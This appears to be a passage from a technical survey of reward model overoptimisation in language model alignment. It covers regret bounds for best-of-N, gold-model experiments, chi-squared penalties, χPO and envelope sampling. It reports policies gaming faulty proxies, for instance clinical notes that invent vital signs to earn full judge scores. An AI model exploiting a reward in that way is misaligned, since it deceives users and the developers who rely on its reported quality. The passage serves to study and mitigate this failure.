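Huang and colleagues turn this into a bound on regret in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* Let rewards lie between 0 and R, and let C(π_c) be the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. Once N is large compared with C(π_c)·log(R/ε), their Theorem 3.1 bounds the regret, up to a constant factor, by

R·C(π_c)·log(R/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a draw as good as one from π_c. The second is the error bound above. With R = 1, C(π_c) = 2 and ε = 0.001, the two terms are equal at N ≈ 580, where each is 0.024. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of ε√C(π_c), which is only 0.0014 here. When N is chosen to minimise the bound, the bound shrinks like ε^(2/3) instead of ε, so halving it requires cutting the proxy's error by a factor of almost three.

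Their Theorem 3.2 shows that a better proof wouldn't remove the problem. For large N, regret in some cases is of order ε√N, up to logarithmic factors, even though the comparison policy is easy to cover. For every N, there is also a case with regret of order ε^(2/3). This hard case can depend on N, so a given N may do better on a particular problem, but no rule for choosing N from ε and C(π_c) can guarantee regret of lower order than ε^(2/3).

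Best-of-N does much better if the comparison policy makes no response more than W times as likely as the base model does. Choosing N of order W·log(R/ε) then gives regret of order ε√(W·log(R/ε)), which is again proportional to ε apart from the logarithm. For instance, if a checker accepts 5% of the base model's answers, the policy that gives only accepted answers has W = 20. With ε = 0.001, about 140 draws bring the bound to 0.012.

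### Is squared error the right yardstick?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring the proxy by its squared error. Doubling every proxy reward changes the squared error but not how the proxy ranks the responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about adding a constant. Also, when people only compare responses, nobody observes a numerical true reward, and it isn't clear that one exists beyond the ranking.

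Sriraman and Block instead draw two responses from the base model and ask how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which is better, counting a tie in only one of them as half a disagreement. Call this rate ε_pw. They also change the goal from mean true reward to the win rate, the chance that the policy's response beats one from the base model. Their bound on the regret in win rate is, up to a constant,

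N·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_π_ref[max(π_c(y)/π_ref(y) − M, 0)], with M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

The second term is the part of the comparison policy that lies above M times the base probability, which N draws can't reliably reproduce. A matching lower bound shows that, if N is well chosen, no other way of selecting from base samples does better by more than a logarithmic factor.

The two results don't contradict each other, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge. Win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing response is, so a policy that is slightly better than the base model 99% of the time and disastrous 1% of the time has a win rate of about 99%. Sriraman and Block also show that a small ε_pw doesn't guarantee a small regret in mean true reward. Their result is therefore much more reassuring to someone ranking chatbots by preference than to someone worried about rare disasters. If the true reward is either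 0 or 1, the goals of high win rate and high mean true reward coincide up to a constant factor, and Huang and colleagues had already found that a well-tuned best-of-N does well in that case.

The objection about scale also applies only to best-of-N. The tilt depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order, so a measure that ignores scale can't be used to predict what KL-regularised training will do. A low error on either measure doesn't guarantee that a large N is safe. In the running example, ε_pw is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, but at N = 1,000,000 best-of-N still returns a bad response 63% of the time.

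### The first gold-model experiments

Finding where real reward models fall between these extremes requires the true reward of many thousands of responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels, optimised against them, and scored the results with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully.

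The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, and the base model's mean gold reward set to 0, these curves fitted well:

- best-of-N: d·(a − b·d);
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. By these formulas, the gold reward falls back to the base model's level at 4 times the KL where it peaks for best-of-N, and at 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats by the usual formula), and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (10 nats). The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate close to the base model.

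If the reward error were normal and independent of the true reward, the true reward would grow in proportion to d and never fall, so b would be 0. The measured decline therefore implies that the errors had heavier tails or depended on the true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the proxy's failures mainly to responses unlike its training data. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which fell roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

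Results for individual prompts vary a lot around the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples from the base model was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the top answer was about a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

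Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, and also for the same amount of overoptimisation, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given KL, as the theory implies, but did not improve the gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was all error. The penalty worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. They set the penalty to zero in all their other runs, so those runs test the effect of moving away from the base model, not the tilted distribution itself.

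They also used the fitted curve to predict what would happen if developers retrained the reward model k times during optimisation. If a and b stay constant and the distances d add up, the final gold reward rises by b·d·log k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulations with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

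### Other methods and other curves

Direct preference methods, which fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, also overoptimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three such methods and seven values of β to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, and with the weaker penalties it often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model, trained with the most conservative method, hardly deteriorated.

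Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well as their curve. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't show which formula best describes it.

Recent experiments differ in what happens to the gold score once it stops rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) rewarded a policy for meeting lists of written criteria and measured its quality on different, harder medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, but the gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing.

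*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states as a theorem that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once under best-of-N as N grows. This holds if average quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases, but not in general. Suppose responses between the 80th and 95th percentiles of proxy reward are good, as are those between the 99.8th and 99.95th, and all others are worthless. The chance of a good response is then 51% at N = 9, 12% at N = 70 and 47% at N = 900, before it falls towards zero. The condition may typically hold for averages over many prompts, but a developer who sees the true reward fall can't rule out a later recovery, or a second fall after that.

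### How far the preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean scaling law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes the law given earlier, in which the achievable gain in true reward grows as the square root of min(K, log M), where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons.

The K part is the square-root bound for rewards with light tails. The log M part comes from counting the responses compared, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the paper's model treats true rewards as independent, any other response has only the average expected reward. The learner therefore can't do better than choosing the best compared response that suits the prompt. If a response suits a given prompt with probability p, at most about 2pM of the compared responses do. The largest of n normal draws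 exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average.

A simple scheme that comes close to this limit is to choose √(2M) responses, compare every pair, and pick the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. For M = 300,000 and p = 1, that means ranking 774 responses. The large-sample formula gives a gain of about 3.6σ, against an upper limit of 5.2σ. Random label errors don't change the growth rate, but the pattern takes more data to appear.

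The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers sampled 600 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and paired them up, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained separate proxies on datasets of various sizes, starting at 600 comparisons. In some runs, they always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. In others, they picked the preferred response at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which changed a third of the labels.

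They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, optimised against each proxy with best-of-N or the tilt, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of optimisation. For each setting, they fitted a straight line to ten of these peaks against each of four functions of M. The table gives the share of variation each line explains (R²) for five of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
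|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | exact | tilt | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilt | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilt | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The returns to data clearly diminish very fast, and best-of-N and the tilt behave almost identically. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. Between M = 600 and M = 300,000, √(log M) is almost linear in log M (R² of about 0.998), so the two fits are hard to tell apart. The square root fits significantly better for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The difference is not statistically significant for the smallest proxy, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels.

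The fit is also weak evidence about why the law holds. The test prompts were new, so the proxies had to generalise to responses that no comparison had covered, a situation the model excludes. The datasets grew from 2 to 1,000 prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so more varied prompts could explain the improvement just as well as more comparisons could. The gold rewards also weren't exactly normally distributed. On all four prompts that the paper examines, low scores were more spread out than high ones.

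If the law is right, the limit on the gain in reward rises slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 40%. Raising it another 40% would take about 90 billion comparisons.

Under the paper's rule, the KL budget should grow like log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies 2.3 more nats. With a normally distributed proxy, β should fall only like 1/√(log(pM)). The rule is useful for adjusting the budget but poor for choosing its initial value. For M = 300,000 and p = 1, the upper limit stops growing at 13.3 nats, while the all-pairs scheme stops gaining at about 6.7. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, and a p of 0.01 would lower both figures by 4.6 nats.

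The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The pool of 8,192 responses also limits best-of-N to 8.0 nats, a little below the limit for the tilt.

The model also does not explain why exceeding the KL budget would do harm. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so it is right on average about whatever response the optimiser picks, and extra KL brings no benefit but does no harm. The warning against a larger budget is based on the declines that experiments find with trained proxies, which are not guaranteed to be right on average about the chosen response.

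### Accuracy and the speed of training

Developers usually choose reward models by accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a perfectly accurate reward model can be nearly useless for reinforcement learning. Imagine a policy in which every response has its own adjustable score (logit). Raising that score changes the expected proxy reward at the rate

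π(y)·(r̂(y) − E_π[r̂]).

If the policy's responses all have nearly the same proxy reward, these rates are all close to zero, and training gets almost no signal. The sum of their squares is at most the variance of r̂ under the policy. For general language models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. This can happen even when the proxy ranks all responses correctly, because the gaps between their rewards can be tiny.

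The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a gold reward model, with all rewards put on a common scale. The proxies differed in how many of their training pairs came from the initial policy; the rest came from a public dataset. Another reward was the gold reward with the gaps between its scores compressed.

| Reward used for training | Variance under the initial policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
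|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, gaps compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward did. Across the five proxies and the compressed gold reward, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations are based on only six points, and the inclusion of the deliberately compressed reward partly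 explains the negative correlation with accuracy.

These results concern the speed of optimisation, not the final optimum. A proxy that compresses the gaps between rewards acts much like a larger β, and the gold reward has zero error at any variance. In longer runs with a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Proxies that were accurate on the dataset's responses but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation, so accuracy on the policy's own responses still matters. In best-of-N sampling, the speed problem doesn't arise, and a perfectly accurate proxy is always optimal.

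Other studies find that reward model accuracy is a weak guide to policy performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between the two, and finds that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies that perform differently. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and performance for direct preference methods once they compared models of the same size. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained on them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the highest-scoring policy.

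Such comparisons often cover a narrow range of accuracies, which weakens any correlation. In *R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that explain their judgements, accuracy on one benchmark varied only between 73% and 76%, and its correlation with later performance was 0.37. For a score that also required a sound explanation, the correlation was 0.95.

### What gold models can't reveal

A gold model is a stand-in for human judgement. If it shares an error with the proxy reward model, such as overrating confident answers with invented citations, the experiment won't detect that error. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, and that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reduces the risk of shared errors by using two gold models from different families and a judge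 from a third, but all three are still models rather than human judges.

These experiments also can't detect very rare errors, since even 60,000 base responses would probably include none from the bad group. This hardly matters for best-of-N with that many draws, because it won't sample from the group either. But a training run at low temperature might produce responses from the group, and a best-of-N curve would not show that risk.

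Studies seldom measure the base error and the coverage coefficient for the same policy, so there is little direct evidence on how close real proxies come to the worst case ε√C. They usually report KL together with accuracy or validation loss, the proxy's average loss on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues suspected that proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data, but found only weak support for this. A pool of responses scored by both models already contains most of the data needed for a direct test. After matching the two reward scales, one could compute ε from the pool and C from the tilt's weights at moderate β, then compare the actual error under the tilt with ε√C.

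## Methods that make accuracy carry over

A developer with an imperfect proxy can change the penalty so that rare responses gain probability much more slowly as β falls. The developer can instead correct the proxy before optimising against it, using labels on the kinds of response that optimisation would favour.

### Penalising the coverage coefficient

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the proxy's mean absolute error, ε√C, depends on the coverage coefficient. The usual objective penalises the KL divergence instead, which can stay small while C becomes enormous. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues penalise C itself:

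maximise over π: E_π[r̂(y)] − (β/2)·(C(π) − 1).

Since C − 1 is the standard chi-squared divergence, the method has the name chi-squared regularisation.

To find the optimum, write the objective in terms of the density ratio w. Apart from a constant, it is the average of w·r̂ − (β/2)·w² under the base distribution. The ratios must average to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this. It remains to maximise w·(r̂ − λ) − (β/2)·w² separately for each response, with w at least 0. This is a parabola in w with its peak at (r̂ − λ)/β, so

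w(y) = max{(r̂(y) − λ)/β, 0}.

Responses that score below the multiplier λ get a probability of zero. Above λ, the density ratio grows linearly with r̂/β, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, λ can't be lower than −β, because every ratio would then exceed 1, so no response becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, this limit is 21, compared with exp(R/β), or 485 million, for the KL penalty.

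In the running example, the bad group's probability under the new penalty is about p·(1 + m/β), where m = 0.5 is the proxy margin. This approximation holds until the probability becomes large.

| β | Bad group, KL penalty | Bad group, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% | 0.0006% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.0011% |
| 0.025 | 99.8% | 0.0021% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.05% |
| 0.000001 | almost 100% | 50% |

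The same β doesn't impose the same degree of caution under both penalties, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The important difference is how the bad group's rarity affects the β at which its probability reaches one half. Under the chi-squared penalty, that β is 2pm, so it is a million times smaller for a group a million times rarer. Under the KL penalty, the same change in rarity would only halve it.

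Improvements that are common among base responses are still easy to obtain. If 5% of base responses are good and have a proxy reward 1 higher than the rest, the tilted policy puts nearly all its probability on them once β falls to 0.05.

### Why only the comparison policy's coverage matters

Let π be the optimum and π_c any comparison policy. Since π maximises the objective, its proxy reward falls short of π_c's by at most (β/2)·(C(π_c) − C(π)). Adding the Cauchy–Schwarz error terms for both policies gives

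regret ≤ ε√C(π_c) + (β/2)·C(π_c) + [ε√C(π) − (β/2)·C(π)].

The optimised policy's own coverage coefficient appears only in the bracket. There the error grows like √C(π) and the penalty like C(π), so the bracket can't exceed ε²/(2β), however far π has moved. Therefore

regret ≤ ε√C(π_c) + (β/2)·C(π_c) + ε²/(2β).

This step fails for the KL penalty. With a normally distributed proxy, for instance, √C equals exp(KL), so the error bound ε√C exceeds β·KL once KL is large enough.

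Choosing β = ε/√C(π_c) makes the last two terms add up to ε√C(π_c), so the regret is at most 2ε√C(π_c). This bound is within a factor of eight of the worst-case lower bound for every algorithm. If the comparison policy is the base model and β = ε, the resulting policy is at most 2ε worse than the base model.

However, a developer seldom knows ε or C(π_c). Setting β = ε removes the need to know C(π_c) but weakens the bound, from 20ε to about 60ε against a policy with a coverage coefficient of 100. Huang and colleagues prove that when a class of reward models defines the policies, some β gives the better rate against all comparison policies at once, but they say it is unclear how to find that β from data.

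Underestimating ε is the more dangerous mistake. In the running example, if the base sample misses the bad group, the estimate of ε is zero, the recommended β is also zero, and the bad group gets all the probability. Ordinary errors offer some protection. If the proxy is typically off by 0.1 on common responses, even a small sample reveals that error, and the recommended β is large enough to keep the bad group very rare.

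The penalty also limits the probability of good rare responses. If the rare group were excellent and the proxy scored it correctly, the group would still have a probability of only 0.07% at β = 0.0007, the value that suits ε = 0.001 and a comparison policy with C = 2. The regret bound doesn't usefully limit this loss, because a policy that gives only responses from the group has a coverage coefficient of a million, which makes the bound 2 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

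The guarantee also assumes that people's choices reflect an underlying reward. But preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The natural goal is then a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of that policy isn't enough. They construct two cases and show that every algorithm has an average shortfall of at least 1/8 in one of them, however many comparisons it sees.

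### A one-line change to direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, relies on the fact that the KL-regularised optimum satisfies

r̂(y) = β·log w(y) + a constant for the prompt.

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the constant, so β·log w can replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The chi-squared penalty alone doesn't allow this substitution, because all responses below the threshold have w = 0 whatever their exact reward. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty as well, which keeps every probability above zero. The optimum then satisfies

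r̂(y) = β·(w(y) + log w(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

The method replaces log w with w + log w in the training code and clips the resulting reward gap between the two responses to the interval from −2R to 2R. When w is small, the logarithm dominates and the method behaves like the original. When w = 1,000, the logarithm is 6.9 and the new expression is 1,006.9, so making a response a thousand times as likely requires a far larger reward than in the original.

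They tested the change, which they call χPO, on summaries of Reddit posts, using a language model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline, with standard errors over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | Original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
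| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO is much less sensitive to a poor choice of β or to long training. Part of this is simply stronger regularisation, since at equal β it includes the whole KL penalty and adds another, and its policies did stay closer to the base model. The best settings of the two methods are statistically indistinguishable. χPO also deteriorated after four passes at β = 0.05.

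### Pessimistic sampling

Sampling from the chi-squared optimum also takes little compute and no training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues draw N responses from the base model and choose λ so that the weights max{(r̂ − λ)/β, 0} average 1 over these responses. The sampler then draws a second batch of N responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more response from the base model.

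Rejection sampling takes about as many draws as the largest density ratio, so pessimistic sampling needs on the order of R/β draws, up to a logarithmic factor. Rejection sampling from the KL tilt can need exp(R/β). At the best β, pessimistic sampling takes about R·√C(π_c)/ε draws, again up to a logarithmic factor, or 1,400 in the case with ε = 0.001 and C = 2. The paper proves that any method that reaches the optimal regret by sampling and scoring must have this dependence on 1/ε.

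Unlike best-of-N, the method has separate settings for caution (β) and computation (N). For a fixed β, the regret bound holds at every sufficiently large N. Performance that starts out better than the bound guarantees can still decline as N grows, but not below that guarantee.

The experiments compared the sampler, at its best β, with best-of-N at N = 8,192. The base model was Phi-3-Mini, and the tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the base model for four reward models, from smallest to largest.

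| Task and method | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | ARMO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.87 ± 0.94 | 5.61 ± 0.92 | 12.03 ± 0.90 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 13.12 ± 0.96 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.71 ± 4.76 | 14.29 ± 5.24 | 24.48 ± 5.55 | 21.12 ± 5.58 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.61 ± 5.50 | 7.57 ± 6.05 | 25.41 ± 6.10 | 16.20 ± 6.42 |
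| MATH, pessimistic | 3.41 ± 3.84 | 18.36 ± 4.02 | 41.47 ± 4.30 | 26.72 ± 3.98 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.32 ± 3.98 | 15.36 ± 4.27 | 41.74 ± 4.35 | 21.72 ± 4.19 |

On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, best-of-N performed worse than the base model, but pessimistic sampling didn't. Pessimistic sampling has the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but that GSM8K result is the only one in which the error ranges don't overlap. The setup also favours pessimistic sampling, because the researchers tuned β but left N at a large fixed value. Huang and colleagues suggest that right-or-wrong tasks are unlikely to show a large advantage, since theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N does nearly as well on them. They expect a larger gap where quality is graded more finely, for instance by the correctness of a whole proof, but haven't tested this.

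### Choosing which responses to label

A more cautious optimiser still has to work with a faulty proxy. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which responses an expert should label so that the repaired proxy is safe to optimise. Their method, envelope sampling, starts from the second-order bound on KL-regularised regret, which depends on the variance of the error along the path of tilts between the repaired proxy and the true reward. If the labelled responses come from a distribution ρ, then

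KL-regularised regret ≤ (1/(2β)) · G(ρ) · Var_ρ(Δ).

Here Δ is the error left after the repair. The coverage factor G(ρ) is the largest ratio of a tilted density to ρ, over all responses and all tilts on the path. Labelling base responses can make Var_ρ(Δ) very small even when G(ρ) is very large.

Because the path depends on the unknown true reward, the method assumes that the true reward and the repaired proxy both belong to a known set of rewards around the current proxy. It then finds the ρ with the smallest worst-case coverage factor over that set. For each response y, let the envelope e(y) be the highest probability y can have after tilting by a reward in the set. The worst-case coverage factor of ρ is the maximum of e(y)/ρ(y). This maximum is at least the ratio's average under ρ, which equals the sum of e(y) over all responses. Choosing ρ proportional to e makes the ratio constant,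 so the maximum equals the average and no other distribution does better. The argument comes from a theorem by Shtarkov in data compression theory.

For a particular set, the envelope has a simple formula. Suppose the true reward differs from the proxy by an amount whose standard deviation under π̂ is at most M and whose range is at most S. The most effective way to raise one response's probability is then to raise its reward alone. If that response has probability s under π̂ and its reward rises by σ, its odds grow by a factor of exp(σ/β), so

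e = s / (s + (1 − s)·exp(−σ/β)), with σ = min{M/√(s(1 − s)), S}.

The formula requires only the probabilities from the policy trained on the unrepaired proxy. Compared with that policy, the envelope shifts labels towards responses that the policy rarely produces. The limit S keeps the envelope from becoming almost uniform over all rare strings, nearly all of which are useless.

One can draw from the envelope by sampling from π̂ and accepting each response with probability exp(−S/β)·e/s. This is practical only when S/β is moderate. In one small simulation, one accepted sample would take about 240,000 draws on average, and in another 13 million. The alternative is to train the base model on the proxy reward plus a bonus of β·log(e/s). The exact optimum of this objective is the envelope. This worked in settings small enough to list every output, but Dandapanthula and colleagues haven't yet demonstrated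 it at scale for language models.

The set of plausible rewards is the weakest part of the argument. The researchers concede that one typically can't verify that the true reward lies near the proxy. In the clinical experiment, they set S between 2 and 256 for each transcript to reach a target acceptance rate. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can vary by at most 2. S was effectively a tuning parameter, so the experiment tests the method more than the theorem.

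### How many labels it takes

In the stylised model, a label corrects only its own response. If K = 1,000 bad responses have a total base probability of 10⁻⁶, finding nearly all of them takes about seven billion labels on responses sampled from the base model. With envelope sampling, 2(K + 1)·log(K/δ) labels are enough to find all of them with probability 1 − δ, which is about 20,000 labels for 95%. No labelling distribution can do much better. With 1,800 labels, any distribution would leave at least a dozen bad responses unlabelled with 95% probability.

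The result requires β to be at or below the crossover temperature. At those temperatures, the policy trained on the faulty proxy gives a bad response at least half the time, so labelling that policy's outputs would find all the bad responses about as quickly. The stylised model therefore shows a huge advantage over labelling base samples, but none over this simpler method.

The envelope also can't distinguish a harmless rare response from a harmful one until someone labels it. In simulations with four bad outputs that the proxy overrated to different degrees, removing over 90% of the regret took up to 16 labels with one good output, 32 with five and 64 with thirteen. A language model has far more harmless responses than that, so the method depends on labels that generalise.

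### Clinical notes and sycophantic answers

The clinical experiment tested this kind of generalisation. Another model used eight labelled notes to rewrite the instructions of the judge that overrated invented vital signs. The envelope version used notes on the same eight consultations, but written by a policy already trained against the unrepaired judge. In one consultation, the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal. The policy's note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and several other readings, and the judge gave it 18 points out of 18.

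The researchers then trained the base model against each repaired judge. They also tried labelling notes directly from the policy trained on the unrepaired judge, without the envelope's reweighting. The results after 64 updates cover 192 notes per method, from three runs.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality | Notes with three or more invented readings | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
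| Base model | 0.589 | 29 of 192 | 6.72 |
| Policy trained on the unrepaired judge | 0.680 | 1 of 192 | 3.56 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 of 192 | 4.62 |

The untrained model had a quality of 0.651. After 128 updates, quality was 0.658 with envelope labels and 0.563 with base labels, a difference of 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). At that point, 1.0% of the notes in the envelope version had three or more invented readings, compared with 19.8% in the base version. The two versions had not differed after 32 updates, so a short trial run would not have revealed the problem.

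The rewritten instructions suggest why the labels mattered. In one run, the version based on base-model notes did warn against inventing readings, but it normally only capped the affected item at 1 point out of 2, while a note with no vital signs got 0. Inventing them could still pay. The version based on envelope notes gave 0 to any invented set of readings. (The quality scores came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not from physicians.)

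The trivia experiment computes the tilts exactly, which removes training noise. Each label corrected the score of one answer. At β = 0.25, the envelope gave the wrong answer about half the time, compared with 3.1% for the base model.

| Source of labels | Error rate after 256 labels | Average draws to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Policy trained on the unrepaired judge | 4.8% | 1,055 |
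| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

With 64 envelope labels, the error rate was still 20.3%, and at β = 0.125 it was 47.3%. A partial repair may therefore not be enough when optimisation is strong.

### Labelling the current policy in rounds

In iterated RLHF, an established practice, developers train a policy, collect labels on its responses, refit the reward model and train again. Training the policy serves as the search for the proxy's errors, so developers don't have to specify a set of plausible rewards. Each round requires a new batch of labels and another training run.

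A single round worked well in the clinical experiment, where it was at least as good as the envelope, though the two methods had 17 of their 24 notes in common. A single round fails when the proxy overrates several kinds of response to very different degrees. In one simulation, four bad outputs had proxy rewards of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The policy produced the first almost every time, so labels on its outputs corrected only that output's reward and left the regret above 3.4 at every budget. With 64 envelope labels, the regret was below 0.2.

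This comparison is somewhat unfair to iterated labelling, which would continue past the first round. At β = 0.5, with the four bad outputs equally common under the base model, the first has a probability of 99.7% after the tilt. Once its score is corrected, the second has a probability of 96%. Correcting the second leaves the third at 49%, and correcting the third leaves the fourth at about 5%. Four rounds of 16 labels would almost certainly find the first three and would find the fourth about 70% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues compare only one round, so it remains open whether the envelope saves labels over several rounds or mainly saves training runs.

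Iterated labelling misses good responses that the proxy underrates, because training moves the policy away from them. The envelope gives these responses more weight. Adding some base-model responses to each batch is a simpler remedy when the underrated responses are common, although in the simulation with four bad outputs, mixing the two sources did no better than using the policy's outputs alone.

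### Variants that select among samples

Some recent methods adjust how a sampler chooses among N base responses and leave the model and the proxy unchanged. As with best-of-N, no response can become more than N times as likely.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu and colleagues adapt the penalty to each prompt, using a family of divergences that runs from KL to chi-squared. They estimate from the sampled scores how many responses are near the maximum proxy reward, and move towards the chi-squared end when there are many. In tests on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and the general instructions in AlpacaFarm, the true reward from best-of-N eventually fell as N grew to 1,024. Pessimistic sampling avoided this decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive method also avoided it, and reached higher true rewards than pessimistic sampling.

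Hsu and colleagues' formula for the chi-squared weights leaves out the threshold λ, which rises as β falls in the exact optimum. Without it, the weights can't concentrate on the best candidates, so the comparison may exaggerate how early pessimistic sampling levels off. More basically, the shape of the proxy's score distribution doesn't show whether high scores are correct. When top scores are rare, the method moves towards the KL penalty, under which one overrated response can gain most. They also warn that their tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

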